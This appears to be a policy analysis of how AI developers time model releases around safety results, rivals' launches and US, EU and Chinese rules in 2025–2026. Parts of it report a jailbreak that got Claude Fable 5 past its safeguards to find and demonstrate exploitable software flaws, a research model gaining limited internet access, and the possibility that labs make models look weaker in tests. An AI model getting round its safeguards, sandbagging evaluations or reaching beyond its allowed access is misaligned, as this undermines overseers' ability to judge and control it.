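Developers sometimes act on worrying results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged it too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave selected organisations access instead, and later added about 150 more. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as having similar abilities but with safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations.

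This is good evidence that a test result can change a release. Anthropic gave up about two months of sales to the general public, in a market where models lose value quickly. The loss was probably smaller than it sounds, because selected organisations were already using the model and the announcement advertised its capabilities. The wait was also short compared with the 24-week head start for defenders that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview. However, their figure assumed a general release of the same model, and Fable 5 had added protection. According to the Center for AI Safety, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around that protection within days. Anthropic replied that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to such attacks.

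In February 2026, two months before the decision, Anthropic dropped its original policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

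This is a rare inside account of the drawback of strict rules mentioned earlier. Staff can avoid a bad result by launching before a test ends or by interpreting an unclear result generously, and the second can't be detected from the release date. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless wants Anthropic to restore the commitment to pause. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without such a rule, which shows that a company can do so, but it was also free to release the model.

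OpenAI has paused work twice since the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August. Under the new procedures, staff must immediately stop a training run or test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a safety alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many jobs stayed on hold until the company moved them to more secure systems.

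The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI has since introduced reviews before models move from research to internal use, and again before release.

Pausing training does not necessarily delay a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks after the August announcement, and it had published no schedule that would show whether the pause affected that date. It also had other reasons to look cautious, including a formal investigation of the attack that California opened in August, according to the state Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner still called the first pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI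 safety standoff* (2026). She argued that developers need however long it takes to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a delay of fixed length.

### Why the documents rarely show motive

Safety documents can show the order of some events. The GPT-5.3-Codex card shows that OpenAI had results from outside testers by 5 February, and according to the account of GPT-4o, the party invitation came before the tests. But a card published on launch day doesn't show whether the company set the date before or after it saw the results. The company also writes the card to explain why the launch is acceptable, so it has little reason to mention other dates it considered or a rival that worried its executives.

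The records that would show how developers time their releases are internal. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies disclose evidence about risks and public bodies verify it. Verification is proving difficult. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even investigators with the legal power to demand documents have seen little of what OpenAI's managers wrote to one another. Those investigators were asking about security incidents, not launch dates.

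## AI releases and rivals' launches

A rival's launch is easier to study than an unpublished safety result because the launch date is public. But it is hard to show that another company changed its own release date in response.

### OpenAI's "code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in an internal memo, as Goldman (2025) reported. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed several other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5.

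The best evidence that OpenAI hurried is press coverage from before the launch. In the week of the memo, 9to5Mac wrote that the code red would reportedly bring the next ChatGPT upgrade sooner than expected. It cited a report in The Verge, whose sources said OpenAI was planning its "first response to Gemini 3" for 9 December. They were off by only two days, so they probably knew the schedule. An internal plan from before Gemini 3 with a later launch date would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI has not published one.

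OpenAI's executives denied that the code red determined the timing of the release. Fidji Simo, who runs its consumer products, said it had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Executives also said that OpenAI had worked on the model for "many months" and develops several models at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

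OpenAI had worked on GPT-5.2 for months, so it didn't build the model in response to Gemini 3, but a company can still move the launch of a nearly finished model. The executives added that some business customers had been testing it for "several weeks". Kahn takes this to mean that the model was complete before the code red. However, Gemini 3 had been out for more than three weeks when the executives said this, so the testing could have started after Google's launch. Simo's remark about the week is a direct denial, but OpenAI would not want to look panicked.

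Garner, in *When Speed Beats Perfection*, repeats a report that some OpenAI employees wanted more time before GPT-5.2's release and that managers overruled them. The account is second-hand, and colleagues often disagree about when a product is ready. Garner also calls GPT-5.2 a modest improvement, but OpenAI reports that it matched or beat human experts on 70.9 percent of tasks in a test of professional work, compared with 38.8 percent for GPT-5 and 53.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Neither Garner's assessment nor OpenAI's figures show how much a few more weeks would have improved the model.

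The evidence that Gemini 3 led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 earlier is therefore moderate. Journalists reported the faster schedule in advance, which is better evidence than the timing of the two releases alone, but there is no record of the decision itself. The evidence that Gemini 3 delayed other OpenAI products is stronger, because OpenAI explicitly postponed them as part of the code red.

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had declared several earlier code reds to focus staff on a single goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). A dated list of these code reds, with the launch schedules before and after each, would be a much better test than this single case.

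### Two launches within minutes

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Both companies presented their models as useful for professional work beyond coding. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) calls the launches a duel.

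The two companies had the same reason to launch that week. The Super Bowl, the biggest event of the year for American advertisers, was on Sunday 8 February. Anthropic had spent millions of dollars on satirical advertisements for it (Goldman, 2026), and OpenAI advertised its Codex app. A company that had paid for such an advertisement would want its newest model on sale by then. If each company had independently picked a day at random from Monday to Thursday, they would have had a one-in-four chance of picking the same day.

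Neither company could have built a model in response to the other's launch that morning, but either could have changed the day or hour of its own launch if it had learned of the other's plans. Without an earlier schedule or a message about the decision, the timing is weak evidence that either company did so.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Suppose a developer makes 12 releases a year, its rivals make 24 between them, and they all pick dates at random from 250 working days. The chance that a given release falls on the same day as at least one rival's is 1 − (249/250)^24, or about 9 percent. With 12 releases, the developer would share a release day with a rival about once a year by chance.

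Real launches are concentrated on a few weekdays. Of the ten OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI launches listed earlier around the EU and California deadlines, eight fell between Tuesday and Thursday and none on a Friday. If companies launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, they would have about 150 possible launch days a year, and launches would coincide by chance more often.

The number also depends on what counts as a launch. The earlier list has three main models from Anthropic and four from OpenAI in about six months, which is equivalent to six and eight a year. Counting every major product announcement would give much higher rates. Sherwood News, which sorted both companies' press releases by type, found that their release cycles look very different, so the rates in the table are only illustrative.

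| What is counted | Developer's launches a year | Rivals' launches a year | Possible days | Launches that share a day | Expected coincidences a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer and all its rivals | 12 | 24 | 250 | 9% | 1.1 |
| The same, Tuesday to Thursday only | 12 | 24 | 150 | 15% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, main models only | 6 | 8 | 150 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Two developers, all major announcements | 24 | 24 | 150 | 15% | 3.6 |

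Anthropic and OpenAI both launched main models on 5 August 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss) and again on 5 February 2026. At the rates in the third row, two or more same-day launches in a year would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. This makes pure chance a poor explanation, but the figure overstates the case against it, because nobody would have chosen that year to examine if the launches hadn't coincided. The figure also leaves out shared reasons for choosing a date, such as the Super Bowl.

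How often companies launch within minutes of each other by chance depends on when in the day they usually launch. If launch times were random across an eight-hour working day, two launches on the same day would fall within ten minutes of each other about 4 percent of the time, or about once in 22 years at 1.1 shared launch days a year. If every company launched within the same hour of the morning, it would happen about once in three years. If they all launched at 10 a.m., it would happen on almost every shared day. The companies' habits may therefore explain the few minutes between the February launches better than any reaction does.

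Chance is a much less plausible explanation when a company changes a launch date just after a rival's announcement, but showing that the date changed requires the company's schedules from before and after the announcement. Without them, a researcher could check whether one developer launches just after its rivals more often than just before them. If timing were random, the two would be about equally common. The count has to cover one developer at a time, because each launch just after a rival's is also a case of the rival launching just before, so the two totals would be equal across the whole industry.

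### Launches planned in advance

On 16 April 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI announced a large update to Codex. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter joked that OpenAI must keep two or three finished releases ready to steal attention from competitors. Someone who claimed to work at OpenAI replied that the process was more organic, and that a product released on a given day has "usually been in the works and scheduled for a while". The same person added that journalists and influencers had all published at 10 a.m. Pacific time that day, which OpenAI had arranged well in advance.

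Another comment, preserved in a copy of the thread on frontpage, supports this account. The anonymous commenter wrote that the update had leaked several days earlier and that OpenAI had already said it would come that week. If that is right, OpenAI didn't choose the week in response to Opus 4.7, although it might still have chosen the day for that reason. The evidence that OpenAI rescheduled the update is very weak, particularly since announcements of this size are so frequent.

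Planning ahead limits how quickly a company can react, but "well in advance" could mean a week. Another commenter noted that a company with two big announcements a month only has to hold one back for a couple of days or rush one out slightly early. A company may also have considered rumours about a rival's launch when it set the date.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, a week after Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). This timing, too, is very weak evidence of a reaction. If a rival launches at random 12 times a year, about one release in five will come within a week of the rival's latest launch. A programmer on Hacker News was also expecting a new GPT model "this/next week" when Opus 4.7 came out.

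The programmer advised someone considering a switch from Claude to Codex to wait for the new model before deciding. So a developer can weaken a rival's launch without changing the date of its own, as long as customers believe that a competing model is only days away. Hints and leaks may be an easier response than an early release.

### Whether a rival's launch takes users away

The benefit of launching first depends partly on whether a rival's launch takes a developer's users. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, uses worldwide data on seven AI assistants' phone apps from May 2023 to December 2025 to compare the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches. The total number of daily users rose every time, by an average of 13.7 percent, and the paper reports little sign that one assistant grew by taking another's users. ChatGPT gained users when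 Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude gained users when OpenAI launched o3.

The researchers warn that the launches may not have caused this growth. The market was expanding quickly anyway. Their figures imply that it grew a little less than fourfold over the period, or about 4 percent a month on average. They acknowledge that some of the 30-day windows overlap. Fifteen separate increases of 13.7 percent would have multiplied the market almost sevenfold, so the researchers must have counted some of the growth more than once, unless the market shrank between launches.

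The result still weakens the case that releasing first brings a large advantage. In the preemption game described earlier, the first developer to release takes customers that the second never gets. If a rival's launch instead brings new people to AI assistants and leaves a developer's own users in place, the developer loses much less by releasing second and has less reason to cut testing short.

ChatGPT shows that being first in a market can be very valuable. It still had about 79 percent of daily users in December 2025, three years after its launch, and Cohen and colleagues credit this partly to its early start. But that advantage came from being the first popular assistant, and a developer can't regain it by releasing its next model a week before a rival's. OpenAI's launches have also brought smaller percentage gains as ChatGPT has grown. Its daily users rose by 26.3 percent after o1-preview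 in September 2024 but by only 5 percent after GPT-5 in August 2025.

A growing market can also hide competition for new users. Google's three launches in the data raised Gemini's share by a total of nearly three percentage points, or close to 15 million daily users at the market's size in December 2025. ChatGPT's share fell from 89 to about 79 percent over the period, even as its user count more than tripled. OpenAI might reasonably worry about losing share even though very few users seemed to be leaving.

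The data can't show much about whether Anthropic's Claude drew users away from ChatGPT. Claude had about 2.5 million daily users on phones, compared with ChatGPT's 392 million. Even if all of them had switched from ChatGPT, it would have lost only about 0.6 percent of its users, far too few to notice while it was growing so rapidly.

The same researchers see another example in a boycott of ChatGPT in February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. One of them said in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that millions of people moved towards Claude, yet OpenAI's total number of active users stayed roughly flat, which he attributed to new users drawn in by the publicity. However, OpenAI may still have lost out, because the market had been growing fast and it would probably have gained users without the boycott.

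App data also leave out business contracts and programming interfaces, where OpenAI and Anthropic compete most directly. Kahn notes that Anthropic has a larger share of business customers than OpenAI by some estimates, despite its tiny share of phone users. On the OpenRouter marketplace, most of the revenue share that older models lost went to newer models from rival developers. The February launches were aimed at this kind of customer, so the benefit of launching first may have been larger than the app data suggest.

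Investors are another audience for model releases. Until May 2026 many advisers expected OpenAI to begin the process of going public before Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah, but Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. A company that is about to sell shares has a reason to be seen with the best model that month, even if few customers switch. So does a company recruiting researchers, who may prefer to work for whichever company seems to be ahead. Counts of app users would not measure either motive.

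### Rivals in written safety policies

A rival's release can also change a developer's own safety requirements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception, saying it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

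OpenAI set four conditions for using the exception. It would first confirm that the overall risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's). Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the parts of the new framework that drew criticism.

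The clause doesn't mention release dates, but it could easily affect them. Safeguards take time to build and test, so a developer that needs fewer of them can launch sooner. The last condition should prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, because OpenAI's safeguards would always have to be stronger than the rival's. This protection depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as comparable, when it has a commercial reason to find the rival's safeguards poor. OpenAI's leaders can also reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

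If OpenAI follows its own conditions, the public announcement would give outsiders a rare dated statement that a rival's release had changed its plans. It is less clear whether the clause still stands in its 2025 form. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it considered the original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

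Anthropic does not need a similar exception, because in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute calls this a "walk-back on pause commitments". Keeping such a promise alone puts a developer at a disadvantage, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game. Without it, Anthropic is freer to consider rivals' releases when deciding whether to wait.

The institute also wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Numerical thresholds are harder to reinterpret in the week of a rival's launch. But staff can still adjust a model until it just passes, as may have happened with xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking.

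## The 2026 cases of US government control over releases

Developers usually choose their own release dates, but in June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of two models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first explicit government limit on the release of a frontier model. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

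### From the executive order to the framework

On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on frontier models, hours before the ceremony. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the White House had shown companies a draft on 19 May under which the government would ask for access to certain models at least 90 days before release. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly objected, while OpenAI was in favour. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that the order had no mandatory powers and still "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls".

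The version of the White House order that Trump signed on 2 June asked for no more than 30 days. It describes a voluntary framework in which a developer could also ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get the model next. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers had no procedure for taking part until August.

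The dates in the table come mainly from the order, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), with press reports for the last three rows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
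| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |
| 1 August | The framework is due; officials finish it on time but don't publish it |

### Whether Anthropic rushed Fable 5 through the gap

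Fable 5 came out a week after the order and 53 days before the framework was due. Anthropic may have rushed the model out before officials could set up a review, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

The launch followed a plan that Anthropic had announced before the signing. Its post on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, said it expected to offer models as capable as Mythos to all customers "in the coming weeks". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) dates the announcement to 28 May, so Anthropic probably didn't decide suddenly after 2 June. But it already knew that an order might come. By its own account, it had been working with the government on the order's approach since about late April, and companies had seen the 90-day draft nine days before the post. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these dates whether Anthropic designed its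 schedule to beat the order.

Anthropic also notified government officials several times about the 9 June launch date and they did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before. A company trying to escape scrutiny would probably have been less open, although it might still have preferred a short informal test to a formal 30-day review. The officials' silence may not have meant consent. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

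Anthropic did hurry to release Fable. It wrote in its launch post that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release" and that its priority was to release the model safely "as soon as we could", even if the safeguards blocked too much. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of people working on them. At launch it diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of waiting until it could separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. Anthropic did not mention the order in any of these explanations, and competition and its planned share sale could explain the hurry just as well.

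The gap was also of limited benefit to Anthropic because the framework was going to be voluntary, so the company could have declined a review in August too. The date itself is the only evidence that Anthropic chose 9 June to avoid the framework, as no public document, leak or testimony shows that it did.

### The case for the withdrawal and the case against it

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The next day the government demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. That evening it sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce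 Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive that cutting off everyone was the goal.

The security case for the withdrawal starts with Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily get around those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of risk that would justify government action with any other technology.

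At least five companies besides Amazon called officials about the model, and an official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which summarises the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to give access to, then disclosed that about 50 others already had it. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China, and Anthropic ended its access.

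Delay could itself improve security. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official wanted the model locked down until the government's own defences were stronger, perhaps in a few weeks. This resembles the head start for defenders that Landolt and colleagues modelled. Officials said they used export controls only after spending hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but an Anthropic source described a phone call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. The pressure also led to stricter safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes, and the company eventually trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

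Critics object mainly to the evidence and the procedure. Anthropic says the jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the sort of questions ordinary defenders would ask.

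Many critics still accept that a government should be able to block a dangerous model, and so does Anthropic. Transformer argues that officials acted arbitrarily, with no formal tests or agreed threshold, and only after customers had started using the model. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, which makes it hard to tell whether the decision was about safety or punishment. The Center for American Progress makes the same complaint in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

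The legal basis was weak too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied it to every foreign national. The rules treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as an export, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The same rules don't count giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though skilled people can sometimes work out the source code from it. That weakens an argument the government could make, that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

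The critics have the better public evidence on Amazon's report, because officials never published their tests. That doesn't prove Fable 5 was safe. Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that, during "a brief initial testing window", the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get the model to comply with many kinds of dangerous request.

### GPT-5.6 and a documented change of plan

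The government changed the launch of GPT-5.6, as OpenAI's own statements show without any inference from dates. On 26 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model was launching in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. OpenAI said in its announcement that day that it had restricted access at the government's request. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service.

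Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes the request about GPT-5.6 as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. According to Axios' source, officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI reported that Sol, the best version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much output. It also reported that Sol stayed below the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking.

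Altman told staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and it came after 13 days. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a source says the government approved the release after further testing. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. That was formally correct, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order. But refusing would have been risky, because the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best model. Fear of the same treatment may not be the only reason OpenAI agreed, since the company had been discussing the launch with officials since before the Fable 5 withdrawal.

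This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for any of the legal deadlines, because OpenAI described both its original plan and its reason for changing it on the day. However, it shows a government influencing a launch rather than a developer timing one for its own advantage.

### What it cost to launch first

Being on sale already did not protect Fable 5 from government action, whereas the EU exempts older models until 2027. If a government can act against a model at any time, a developer gains no protection by releasing it the day before a rule takes effect, so launches shouldn't cluster before that date.

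An early launch can still bring in revenue before the government acts. The table shows estimates of how much first-year revenue a developer loses under different paths. As before, the estimates assume that a model's potential revenue falls by 7 percent a week from the day it could first have launched. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Path | Time off general sale | First-year revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
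| GPT-5.6: limited preview, then general release | 13 days | 13% |
| Fable 5: launch, withdrawal and return | About 19 days | 17% |
| Fable 5, if Anthropic had waited until 1 August | 53 days | 43% |
| Fable 5, if it had then added a 30-day review | 83 days | 59% |

These figures are probably too high. Preview partners may have paid for access, and some customers would have used the company's older models in the meantime. Anthropic had also included Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, so it gave up less subscription income than assumed in the table. But the figures leave out the damage to customers' trust when a product suddenly disappears.

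On these assumptions, even launching and then withdrawing a model meant a much smaller loss for Anthropic than waiting for the framework would have, though a larger one than the staged launch that OpenAI accepted. A developer that can get an answer from officials within two weeks therefore has good reason to ask before launching, but one that expects to wait months for a procedure might still gain by launching, even if it thinks the government may intervene.

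### A threshold based on capability

Officials cared more about what the models could do than about when they were released. An official told Axios that the government did not see other models on the market as national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. Anthropic apparently released its less capable Sonnet 5 that summer without going through the administration.

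A developer can avoid a capability threshold by releasing a weaker version or making its model look weaker in tests, but not by launching a week earlier. The startup founder Siméon Campos warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that labs might try to "game" the benchmarks.

The finished framework could also encourage developers to release after their rivals. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". If that means the best model on sale, a developer could avoid review by waiting until a rival had released something stronger. The framework also leaves out open models, although review before release would be especially useful for them because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

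Complaints can also prompt a government response. Jassy raised the jailbreak during a call about something else, and told Bessent that he was worried about every leading model. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and had little obvious reason to want Fable 5 withdrawn, but a less friendly company could now hope to delay a rival's launch by reporting a flaw to the right official. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the withdrawal could discourage developers from being open with the government about future models.

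### Rules that few companies have seen

Planning a launch around the framework is difficult even for companies that commented on a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text when they presented it, so the companies are essentially working from memory (Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026)).

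Outsiders know much less about the framework. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said in October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear who had access to it. There is a security reason to hide the tests, since a published hacking threshold could tell adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous, but that reason does not necessarily justify hiding the procedure or the length of a review.

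A company with good access to officials can find out early whether its model is likely to be covered, then book advertising and computing capacity accordingly. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while the government tested GPT-5.6, and Anthropic sent engineers there to get Fable 5 restored. A small developer may not have the staff to do either. The phone calls that stopped the May order suggest that well-connected people can also change the rules. But Anthropic's weeks of work with officials did not prevent Fable 5's withdrawal.

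### Later releases

After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also started drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four measures: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could find the same flaws. If the government adopts the scale, developers could more easily predict whether a late discovery will stop a launch.

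OpenAI said that government-selected early access should not become "the long-term default". In early July it was still unclear how Google would release its next models, and Google had some influence over this through its comments on the draft. The September accord gives companies no reason to reschedule a launch, because its commitments don't depend on when a model comes out.

If developers now use the framework, the most important date may be the day they first give the government a model. The public launch could follow as soon as the review ends, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether the developer had submitted the model early, late or at a convenient moment.

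### China's check before launch

China has a published law that requires companies to go through a check before launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures don't apply to models that a company only uses internally or doesn't offer to the public in China.

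Chinese officials are largely concerned with political content, while the American framework focuses on hacking. China's published standards let a company prepare its tests before it applies. A technical document from 2024, for example, asks for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. But the company still has to wait for approval, so it doesn't control its launch date.

The internet company Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and to the general public on 31 August, after the regulator granted the first approvals. Several competitors launched their own chatbots the same day. The regulator's timetable explains the shared date better than a race between rivals does.

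## Rule designs that reduce the gain from timing

A government can take the choice of launch date away from developers, as China does with its pre-launch check, or let them choose and reduce what they gain from timing. Fixed-term election laws were meant to stop prime ministers from choosing election dates, but prime ministers found ways around them. Most of the designs below reduce the gain from timing. Each works mainly against one trigger, and some strengthen the incentive to time releases around another.

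### Where to put the legal cut-off

Companies can't rush to beat a rule that applies from the day it is announced, and tax authorities often apply changes this way. US law lets the Treasury apply a tax regulation from the date of a public notice describing what the regulation will contain. On 22 September 2014 the Treasury announced rules against inversions, mergers that move an American company's tax home abroad, and said they would cover deals completed from that day on. The drugmaker AbbVie, which had agreed in July to buy its rival Shire, abandoned the purchase in October.

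Product rules can also use a cutoff date that has already passed. The 2009 US tobacco law gave its full exemption only to products on sale on 15 February 2007, the day the bill's sponsors introduced it. The rush of filings came at a different deadline, March 2011, which was still in the future when the law passed. If the EU had exempted only general-purpose models on the market by December 2023, when negotiators agreed the AI Act, a developer would have gained nothing by launching on 1 August 2025 instead of 2 August.

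However, companies must then plan around a text that may change. The European Commission's original AI Act proposal of April 2021 had no duties for general-purpose models, so a cut-off on that date would have given their developers no warning. Australia's Senate has limited backdating since 1988. If the government announces a tax change but publishes no bill within six months, the Senate's policy is to move the start date to the day the bill appears. Companies can still act on rumours before an announcement, which favours those with good contacts. Some AI developers saw a draft of the June 2026 executive order two weeks before President Trump signed the final version.

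A legislature that wants to exempt existing models for a time can reduce the gain from timing by keeping the exemption short. In the earlier example, complying with a rule costs $2 million. If the developer pays this once per model, it would never pay under the EU's two-year exemption, because a typical model is on sale for only 16 months. To avoid the cost, it would bring forward a release due up to 14 days after the cut-off. With a four-month exemption, like the one the EU gave for marking AI-generated output, the developer would normally pay to keep the model on sale, because more than a quarter of the model's lifetime revenue would still be to come if revenue falls by 7 percent a week. The developer would gain only a four-month delay in spending $2 million, worth about $60,000 at 10 percent interest, so it would bring forward only a release due within two and a half days after the cut-off.

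Lawmakers can apply a duty to anyone who offers a model after the rule's start date, even if the model was released earlier. This suits duties that a company can take up at any time, such as monitoring, security and incident reporting. It works badly for downloadable weights unless the rule also covers hosts, because other companies can keep hosting copies after the developer stops supplying the model.

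Rule designers need to deal separately with the gap between the date a rule applies and the date enforcement begins. In the EU this gap lasted a year, and OpenAI's summary of GPT-5.2's training data, dated 231 days after the model's launch, appeared just before enforcement began. From that day the EU could impose fines and, according to Compliance Hub, a guide for company lawyers, could also demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and take a model off the EU market.

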